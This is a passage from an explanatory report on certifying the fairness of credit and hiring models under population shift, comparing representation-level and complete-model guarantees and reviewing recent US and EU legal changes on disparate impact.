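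With a larger ρ, the worst population can contain more of the people the model handles badly. At ρ = 0.1 the certificate is about 0.121, and the worst population is 41% group A and 54% repayers. At ρ = 0.2 the certificate is about 0.136. With no limit on the distance it would be 0.20, for a population consisting only of repayers in group B. To exclude such lopsided populations, the lender can also limit the difference in group sizes. If the groups' shares may differ by at most 10 percentage points, the certificate at ρ = 0.2 falls to about 0.124.

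If ρ is below 0.071, no population with equal base rates is close enough, and the method gives no certificate. This threshold depends only on the groups' sizes and base rates, so even a model that made no errors would get no certificate. Kang and colleagues, however, take the lack of a certificate as a sign that a model trained on such data is generally not very fair.

They also state that the optimisation problem is convex, which would mean standard software always finds the true maximum. The set of allowed populations is convex, but the quantity to maximise contains the products k_s · r_y, so it can have several peaks. Suppose a model errs on 20% of the repayers in group A, 19% of the non-repayers in group B and nobody else. With no limit on the distance, the true maximum is 0.20, but a search that starts near the other peak stops at 0.19 and gives a certificate that is too low. With two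 groups and two labels, the lender can avoid this by trying a fine grid of values for the two unknowns. With many groups, it would need software for non-convex problems.

### When the people within a cell change

Under general shifting, the error rates can change as well. Kang and colleagues limit them with an earlier bound by Weber and colleagues, which needs only the mean and variance of the loss in a cell and an upper limit on the loss. If a cell has error rate E and its people change by a Hellinger distance of at most t, the new error rate is at most

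E + 2t(1 − t²) · √(2 − t²) · √(E(1 − E)) + t²(2 − t²)(1 − 2E)

For E = 0.10 and t = 0.1, the formula gives 0.20, so a fairly small change can double the error rate. The formula is exact for error rates, because the worst population contains more of the people the model already misclassifies.

The total distance ρ now has to include the change in the cells' proportions and the changes within the cells. For fixed proportions, finding the worst allocation is a convex problem. Kang and colleagues therefore divide the range of each unknown proportion into intervals of 0.005, which gives 200 × 200 = 40,000 small problems for two groups and two labels. For each problem, they use whichever end of the interval makes the result larger, and the certificate is the largest result.

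### From error rates to fairness measures

Kang and colleagues derive fairness from error rates by assuming a bound ε on the error rate in every cell of Q. Each group's true positive rate (TPR) is then between 1 − ε and 1, and its false positive rate (FPR) is between 0 and ε, so neither rate can differ between the groups by more than ε. A group's approval rate is r · TPR + (1 − r) · FPR, where r is the share of the group that repays. Since r is the same for both groups in Q, the parity gap is also at most ε.

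In the example, the highest error rate in any cell is 0.20, so both bounds are 0.20. The overall certificate of 0.1125 doesn't imply them, because one cell's error rate can be far above the average. Under sensitive shifting, the error rates in the cells never change, so the lender doesn't need the optimisation for these bounds either and can compare the rates directly. The true positive rates are 95% and 80% and the false positive rates are both 10%, so the largest difference is 0.15.

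The certified bound of 0.20 on the parity gap holds only in the hypothetical population, where the model approves 52.5% of group A and 45% of group B, a gap of 0.075. In the training population it approves 61% and 38%, a gap of 0.23, which exceeds the bound. A regulator would therefore be wrong to apply the bound to the lender's actual applicants.

A certificate for the overall loss also depends on accuracy as well as fairness. A model that is wrong about 15% of the people in every cell treats the groups equally and has a certificate of 0.15 at every distance. The model in the example gets a lower certificate at ρ = 0.1 and at ρ = 0.2, although it wrongly refuses 20% of the repayers in group B and only 5% of those in group A.

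Equalising the base rates doesn't correct biased labels either. If the records wrongly list some repayers in group B as defaulters, those people stay in the wrong cell, whatever that cell's share of Q.

### Sampling error

The lender knows the cell shares and error rates only from a sample. Kang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each of them, and the optimisation then uses the worst values inside the intervals. If each interval misses the true value with probability at most δ, a certificate for sensitive shifting with four cells holds with probability at least 1 − 8δ. General shifting also needs intervals for the variances, which lowers this probability bound to 1 − 12δ.

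With 10,000 people and 95% confidence, the margins on the error rates in the example are between 0.031 and 0.038. These margins raise the certificate at ρ = 0.1 from 0.121 to at least 0.155. Uncertainty about the cells' shares can raise it further.

Kang and colleagues describe the sample as the training dataset, but a lender should use fresh records, as with the held-out test. They also report using 90% confidence intervals. If each interval separately has 90% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all eight hold together is only 20%, and there is no guarantee for all twelve.

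### Results on six datasets

Kang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult, Compas, Health, Law School, Crime and German credit datasets. For each, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and compared the certificates with the network's losses in 30,000 randomly generated populations with equal base rates. Under sensitive shifting, the highest losses usually came close to the certificate, as one would expect, since the random populations vary the same two proportions that the calculation optimises. Under general shifting, the certificates were looser.

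For Adult, they also compared the trained network with a hypothetical model whose error rate in each of the four cells is 0.148, the network's overall error rate. The last column below is a separate calculation that applies the single-cell formula to the whole population, without splitting it or requiring equal base rates.

| ρ | Sensitive shifting: trained network | Sensitive shifting: equal errors | General shifting: trained network | General shifting: equal errors | Formula for the whole population |
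|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.148 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.261 |
| 0.2 | 0.243 | 0.148 | 0.414 | 0.407 | 0.394 |
| 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.148 | 0.559 | 0.553 | 0.537 |
| 0.4 | 0.349 | 0.148 | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.679 |
| 0.5 | 0.397 | 0.148 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.808 |

Under sensitive shifting, the certificate separates the two models. At ρ = 0.5, the trained network's error rate could reach 0.397 and the other model's could reach 0.148. Under general shifting, the two models differ by at most 0.008. Kang and colleagues point out that the fairer model always does better, but a difference this small would be of little use to a regulator.

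The last column shows a more serious problem for general shifting: the simple formula gives a lower certificate than the paper's in every row. That certificate is valid, since a bound that holds for every population within ρ also holds for those with equal base rates. The paper's certificate is probably higher because its grid takes the worse end of every interval, and these overestimates add up. The true maximum should be lower still, as Adult's group sizes and base rates put the nearest population with equal base rates at a distance of about 0.08, which leaves little room for other changes at ρ = 0.1.

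Kang and colleagues compared their certificate on artificial data with an existing bound for shifted populations and found theirs much tighter. But that bound uses the Wasserstein distance and doesn't require equal base rates, so it covers a different set of populations.

### In what sense it was first

Kang and colleagues' claim that their method is the first fairness certification of a complete model's predictions is wrong if taken literally. FairSquare and VeriFair had verified group fairness for complete decision programs several years earlier. Kang and colleagues cite both, as well as a 2020 paper by Urban and colleagues, *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*. LCIFR's two-part proof also ends in a statement about the complete model's decisions.

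*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) had already provided a guarantee for a trained model on a changed population. Its Shifty algorithms, presented at ICLR earlier the same year, cover cases in which some subgroups become more or less common after training. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the user states the new proportions of the subgroups, either exactly or as ranges. Shifty then runs the usual Seldonian test on held-out data, but bounds the model's unfairness in the new population.

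Suppose a model approves 70% of older men, 50% of younger men, 60% of older women and 20% of younger women. The gap between men and women is 0.20 if half of each sex is young, and 0.26 if 80% of each sex is young. A lender that expects between 50% and 80% of each sex to be young would have to certify 0.26 plus a margin for sampling error. Unlike the certificate of Kang and colleagues, this number describes the gap among people the lender expects to serve.

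The novelty of Kang and colleagues' work is therefore narrower. They were apparently the first to bound the loss of an arbitrary trained model over all populations that have equal base rates and lie within a set distance of the training population.

### Bounding the gap among the people served

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, which appeared at the same conference, bounds the unfairness itself. One of its results concerns a change in base rates while the repayers and the non-repayers in each group stay the same kind of people, as in sensitive shifting. The true and false positive rates then stay the same, so a model that satisfies equalized odds continues to do so. The parity gap can change, but only up to

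new gap ≤ old gap + b_A · | TPR_A − FPR_A | + b_B · | TPR_B − FPR_B |

where b_A and b_B are the largest possible changes in the two groups' base rates. In the example, the gap is 0.075 when both base rates are 50%. If each may change by 10 percentage points, the bound is 0.075 + 0.085 + 0.070 = 0.23, which is exactly the gap in the training population. The bound is exact here because the base rates move in opposite directions. In the other direction, from the training population to equal base rates, the bound is 0.385, although the gap actually falls to 0.075.

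The formula also implies that the better a model separates repayers from non-repayers, the less stable its parity gap is, because its approval rates follow the base rates more closely.

A second result applies when the mix of applicants changes but people with a given record remain as likely to repay as before. Each record's frequency in the new population is its old frequency times a weight. If a group's approval rate is β and the weights have variance v, that group adds at most √(β(1 − β) · v) to the gap. With approval rates of 61% and 38% and weights with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound on what the two groups add together is almost 0.2.

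The paper tests both bounds on 1.6 million US census records. States differed mostly in people's characteristics, while changes within a state from 2014 to 2018 were mostly in the share of people with high incomes. For changes over time, the bound on the parity gap was higher than the real change but of the same order of magnitude. For differences between states, it was useful only for some approval thresholds. Neither assumption held exactly in these data, so the bounds were estimates rather than certificates.

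*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that an informative model can keep demographic parity after the base rates change only if the effects of those changes on the difference between the approval rates happen to cancel out. For the model in the example, if group B's base rate rose by 8.5 percentage points, group A's would have to rise by 7 points to leave that difference unchanged.

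They also show how to estimate a model's performance in the new population before anyone there has repaid or defaulted. If the model approves 45% of group B's new applicants, and its true and false positive rates are still 80% and 10%, then (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or half, of all group B's new applicants would repay. The lender can use this estimate to calculate the expected error rate, and can measure the new parity gap directly from approvals. Their algorithm also uses the estimated base rates to choose a new threshold for each group that restores parity.

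Changing only the sizes of the groups changes a model's overall approval rate but not its parity gap. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* uses this fact to define fairness as stability. A model that approves 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 approves between 40% and 80% of all applicants, depending on the groups' sizes. The width of this range, 0.4, is the parity gap.

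*FairDP* (2023) certifies models trained with differential privacy, assuming that the training and test populations are the same. When the researchers changed the proportions of groups and labels in the test data, the certificates still held for some of the changes, even though the proof doesn't cover them.

The bound over nearby populations in *From Fragile to Certified* covers the opposite case to sensitive shifting. It holds the proportions of groups and labels fixed and lets people's other characteristics change. Its simplest form lets every record move by up to a distance δ, so decisions can change only for people close to the approval threshold. Suppose a lender approves 46% of men and 40% of women. If 2% of the men are within δ of being approved and 3% of the women are within δ of being refused, the gap in approval rates can rise from 0.06 to 0.11.

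The paper also criticises the family of distances that includes the Hellinger distance for ignoring how similar two records are. If all applicants report income in whole thousands of dollars and everyone's income then rises by one dollar, no record in the new population matches one in the old. Hardly any decision would change, but the Hellinger distance between the two populations is 1, the largest possible, while the Wasserstein distance is only one dollar.

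A lender that expects changes in the base rates and in people's characteristics can't simply add the separate bounds. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* notes that combining its two bounds would require information about the population after the first change and before the second.

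## When a representation guarantee is enough and when the complete model must be certified

A regulator who wants assurance that lending is fair can ask the credit bureau to certify its encoder, or ask each lender to certify its finished model. The right choice depends on who the lenders are, what data they use and what the law counts as unfair.

### The argument for certifying the complete model

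Kang and colleagues start from the fact that an applicant receives a decision, not a representation. A representation-level guarantee already limits how unfair the decisions of any lender who uses only z can be, but it doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. A lender that approves people by lottery has a parity gap of 0, and only a test of its decisions would show how inaccurate they are.

The bureau's bound may also be too high for a particular lender. FARE's certificate on the Health data was 39.1%, while the first network trained on the representation had a measured gap of 26.2%. If a regulator allowed a gap of 30%, a held-out test on 5,000 people from each group would let this network pass with a bound of about 28.6%, but the bureau's certificate would not. The bureau could lower its bound by merging more people into the same cells, but every lender might then lose accuracy to guard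 against what some other lender could do. Whether 39.1% is too high depends on which lenders the regulator is worried about. If some may discriminate on purpose, the 26.2% figure is misleading because it describes only one network.

Checking equalized odds requires true labels, and a mortgage bank has repayment records that the bureau lacks. This is a reason to certify the complete model, but a limited one, because a lender learns only whether the people it approved repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the earlier mortgage example, a bank selected 1,600 of the 2,000 experienced workers who would repay and 120 of the 200 young ones. If only those it selects get loans, it never learns that the other 400 experienced workers and 80 young ones would have repaid, so it cannot calculate the true positive rates of 80% and 60% from its own records.

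One remedy is to approve a random 5% of the applicants whom the model would refuse. The bank would then see about 20 of the 400 missing experienced repayers and 4 of the 80 young ones, and could multiply by 20 to estimate the totals. An estimate based on four people is very rough. The bank also has to wait years for the loans to run, and it loses money on those who default.

The most practical objection to relying on the bureau is that lenders may combine z with other information. Where the law allows it, for example, a lender could set a separate approval threshold for each group to make error rates more equal. If z is completely independent of sex, the bureau's certificate could be close to 0, but a lender that approves the top 60% of men and the top 40% of women by score would still have a gap of 0.2. The certificate doesn't limit this gap because it covers only decisions based on z alone,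 and the lender's decisions also depend on s.

Loan officers who overrule the model cause a similar problem, because they know things about applicants that are not in z. The damage is limited if they do so rarely. Let o₀ and o₁ be the shares of each group whose final decision differs from that of a classifier that uses only z. Each group's approval rate can move by at most that share, so

gap of the final decisions ≤ T + o₀ + o₁

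where T is the bureau's certificate. If T is 0.05 and officers reverse decisions for 6% of men and 2% of women, the gap is at most 0.13. With groups of equal size, o₀ + o₁ is twice the overall share of reversed decisions, so the lender can calculate this bound without knowing anyone's sex. With a group that makes up only 10% of applicants, all the reversals might fall on that group, and the lender would have to add up to ten times the overall share.

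The same formula applies when a lender adds a new column of data. The lender keeps a classifier that uses only z, runs it alongside the new model, and counts how often their decisions differ. If they differ for 1% of applicants and the groups are equally large, the bound rises by 0.02.

Overrides can also invalidate a lender's own certificate. If the lender tests its model and then lets officers change the results, it has certified decisions that some applicants never received. It should test the final decisions, which reflect every step between the application and the letter to the applicant.

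### The case for certifying the representation

Luo and colleagues argue that fairness should be the data producer's responsibility, so that any consumer can use the representations safely. One argument for this is that it requires less testing. If 40 lenders each retrain monthly and test every version on 10,000 new people, they need 480 tests and 4.8 million test records a year. The bureau, as the data producer, needs only one test with 10,000 records if the population stays the same, and its certificate also covers future lenders.

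With 95% confidence in each of the 480 tests, an average of up to 24 certificates a year could be too low, but each affects only one lender for a month. The bureau's single certificate has at most a 5% chance of being too low, but an error would affect every lender. The bureau can reduce this risk with a small increase in the margin. With 5,000 people from each group, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the margin for a representation with finitely many values from 0.024 to 0.037.

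A lender may also have no record of its applicants' sex or race, so it cannot count approvals by group. A cooperative lender can send its decisions to the bureau, which looks up each person's group and counts the approvals. Companies in Europe may find it easier to run such tests themselves in future. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment to the AI Act has widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

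Jovanović and colleagues emphasise that a certificate for the representation also covers consumers who actively try to discriminate. A hostile lender could show an auditor a fair model and use another one for its customers, but the bureau's bound covers both models if they use only z. However, a lender determined to discriminate will use whatever other data it has. The bureau could prevent this by running the lender's model on its own computers and giving it only z. The bureau would then see every decision and could also test the model directly. Its certificate is therefore most valuable where someone can enforce the restriction to z but there are too many models, or they change too often, to test each one.

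The representation-level guarantee has its clearest advantage when the lender retrains its model, because the bound does not depend on what the lender predicts or how. Luo and colleagues also state that their guarantee can account for label shift and concept drift, since it assumes nothing about the labels. This is right if the mix of applicants' records stays the same, as when the same kinds of people apply in a recession but repay less often. But label shift usually means that the share of repayers changes while repayers and non-repayers each remain the same kind of people, and that changes the mix of records.

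Suppose everyone who repays has representation z₁ and everyone who doesn't has z₂. If half of each group repays, the distance between the groups is 0. If group B's repayment rate then falls to 30%, the distance rises to 0.2, and a certificate computed before the change may no longer hold.

### Using both

A regulator can use guarantees at both levels. In the method of Ruoss and colleagues, the bureau's proof about the encoder and the lender's proof about the classifier combine into one certificate for the complete model. For group fairness, a lender can publish a bound of 0.08 from a test of its current model and cite the bureau's bound of 0.22 for any later version that uses only z. If each bound has 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

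The table compares a representation-level certificate for the parity gap, a held-out test of the complete model, and the combined certificate of Ruoss and colleagues.

| | Certificate for the representation | Test of the complete model | Combined individual certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The parity gap of every classifier that uses only z | Any measurable gap in one lender's decisions | One applicant and everyone similar under the regulator's rule |
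| Who must cooperate | The bureau, and lenders who agree to use only z | The lender, and someone who knows each person's group | The regulator, the bureau and the lender |
| Data needed | Fresh records with s | Fresh decisions with s, and true labels for error rates | The applicant's record, the encoder and the classifier |
| What voids it | Other data about applicants, a new encoder or a different population | A changed model or threshold, or a different population | A changed encoder, classifier or rule |

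Neither group guarantee holds under every change in the population. Lechner and colleagues proved that any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same decision has a parity gap of 1 on some population. An individual certificate covers one person, so it still holds when the other applicants change. But new applicants need their own certificates, and a smaller share of them may qualify for one.

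### One lender, three events

In the earlier three-value example, group A receives z₁, z₂ and z₃ with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and group B with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With 5,000 people tested from each group, the bureau can certify that the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is at most about 0.22 for every lender. A lender that accepts only people with z₁ or z₃ can certify a bound of about 0.024 for itself.

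**The lender retrains.** As before, the new model stops accepting people with z₃, and the gap rises from 0 to 0.2. The bureau's certificate still holds, but the lender's bound of 0.024 is now far too low. A new test gives a bound of about 0.22, the same as the bureau's.

A smaller change would not have required a new test. By the same reasoning as for overrides, the gap rises by at most the share of decisions that changed in one group plus the share that changed in the other. Here those shares are 20% and 40%, so adding 0.60 to the old certificate gives a bound too loose to be useful. If retraining had changed the decision for 1% of each group, the lender could have raised the certified bound from 0.024 to 0.044 without collecting new data on sex or race.

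**The lender adds a feature.** It buys postcode data and finds that 70% of group A and 30% of group B live in the north, regardless of their representation. The new model accepts everyone with z₁, plus people with z₂ who live in the north. It approves 71% of group A and 39% of group B. The gap of 0.32 exceeds the bureau's 0.22, even though the bureau made no mistake.

A new test by the lender gives about 0.34. If the bureau obtained the postcodes, it could certify about 0.42 for every lender that uses both the representation and the postcode, because the distance between the groups over the six combinations of the two is 0.40. Without new data on groups, the lender would have to take the old bound of 0.22 and add the share of decisions that the postcode reversed in each group. Those shares are 21% in group A and 9% in group B, so the new bound would be 0.52.

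For an individual certificate, the effect of the postcode depends on the regulator's rule for which people count as similar. If similar people must have the same postcode, the lender can repeat its check with the applicant's postcode held fixed. If their postcodes can differ, the check has to succeed for every postcode the rule allows.

**The applicants change.** The lender stops using the postcode and opens branches in another region, where the probabilities of z₁, z₂ and z₃ are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for group A and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for group B. The lender still accepts only applicants mapped to z₁, who are now 60% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap in acceptance rates is 0.4, so both certificates of 0.22 are wrong for the new branches.

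Renewing either certificate requires a sample of the new applicants with their group membership. With 5,000 applicants from each group, both certificates would be about 0.42, because this lender's decisions happen to produce the largest gap the representation allows. The lender could lower its own certificate to about 0.12 by changing its model to accept z₁ and z₃ again, which would reduce the gap to 0.1. The bureau's certificate would stay at 0.42 until it built a new encoder. The certificate of Kang and colleagues could not replace either one, because it bounds the model's error in populations with equal base rates, not the gap between groups among the people who apply.

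### A small gap can fail a legal test

All these figures are differences between approval rates, whereas the four-fifths benchmark uses their ratio. In employment, US agencies have generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest rate for any group. If an employer selects 10% of one group and 2% of another, the gap is only 0.08, but the ratio is 0.2.

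A bound on the gap can still guarantee something about the ratio if the selection rate is known. Let r be the higher of the two rates. The other rate is at least r − T, so

ratio ≥ 1 − T / r

The ratio is therefore at least 0.8 whenever r is at least five times T. With a certificate of 0.08, the employer would have to select at least 40% of the favoured group for this guarantee to hold, and with a certificate of 0.22, no selection rate is high enough.

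The benchmark is especially hard to guarantee from a representation when an employer selects few people. If it hires 5% of the favoured group, T must be 0.01 or less. Even if the sample showed no difference between the groups' representations, the bureau would need about 30,000 people from each group to get the margin that low. The bureau also doesn't know in advance how many people each employer will select.

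Testing the finished process is much more informative here. Suppose an auditor examines 5,000 people from each group and finds selection rates of 10% and 2%. Using exact binomial intervals, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true ratio of the rates is between about 0.14 and 0.28, so sampling error cannot explain the failure.

### United States: employment

The four-fifths benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. It was written for hiring and promotion, so applying it to loans is only an analogy.

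A low ratio does not settle a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on employment discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out three steps. First, the person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

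A certificate for the gap matters mainly at the first step. At the third, a fair representation could serve as an alternative, but only if it works about as well. Classifiers trained on FARE's most accurate representations lost up to about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on census data, and an employer could argue that a tool with that loss is not equally effective.

The office, part of the Justice Department, concluded in this opinion of 9 June 2026 that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It objected that they allow liability for unequal outcomes regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department gave aptitude tests and criminal-background checks as examples of practices that would not violate Title VII merely because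 outcomes differ.

The office regards even a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, an employer that trains an encoder to reduce the gap between racial groups could face a claim, whereas one that only measures the gap in a finished model has not changed any decisions. Using separate thresholds for each group carries a further risk, because since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

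The opinion did not change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. An employment lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association for human-resources managers, noted that private plaintiffs can still sue and that the Guidelines remained in the federal code. The EEOC, however, has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

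In July, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Other agencies could continue to apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that, by late October, the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review. An employer that plans to rely on the four-fifths benchmark in 2027 should check whether the rescission has become final.

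### United States: credit

The federal rules for the credit bureau and its lenders have changed further. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule removed the "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims, from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had included the test since 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer-law organisation.

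Jovanović and colleagues cited 2021 guidance from the Federal Trade Commission as a reason to certify representations. The commission gave up disparate-impact cases this August, arguing that they exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

A lender may still have reasons to limit its gap. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the law, and two organisations sued over the rule in October. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also have their own strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. A national lender therefore can't assume one standard applies to all its customers.

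### New York City and the European Union

New York City's law on hiring tools, the EU's AI Act as adopted, and the US Uniform Guidelines do not name a mathematical certificate as proof of compliance. A certificate may support a company's case under these rules, but the company still has to meet the requirements of each.

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools for employment decisions and was the first law of its kind in the country, according to the city Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Under rules enforced since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The employer publishes the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

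This audit examines a complete tool, so a certificate for an encoder cannot replace it. But a bound for all classifiers partly avoids one of the audit's weaknesses. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% may have a very different ratio from the one it publishes. A certificate of 0.05 limits the gap between groups to 0.05 at every cut-off. At the median, this guarantees a ratio of at least 0.9, because at least half of the better-scoring group lies above it. For the top 5%, it would still allow the employer to select nobody from one group and 5% of each of the others.

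New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. WilmerHale expects the department's enforcement in general to become more aggressive (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act focuses on how companies build and document high-risk systems, which include those for credit assessment and employment. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It sets no maximum gap or minimum ratio. A held-out test could help a provider find such biases, and the bureau's certificate could help document how the bureau dealt with them in the data it supplies.

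These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Existing European laws against discrimination still apply.
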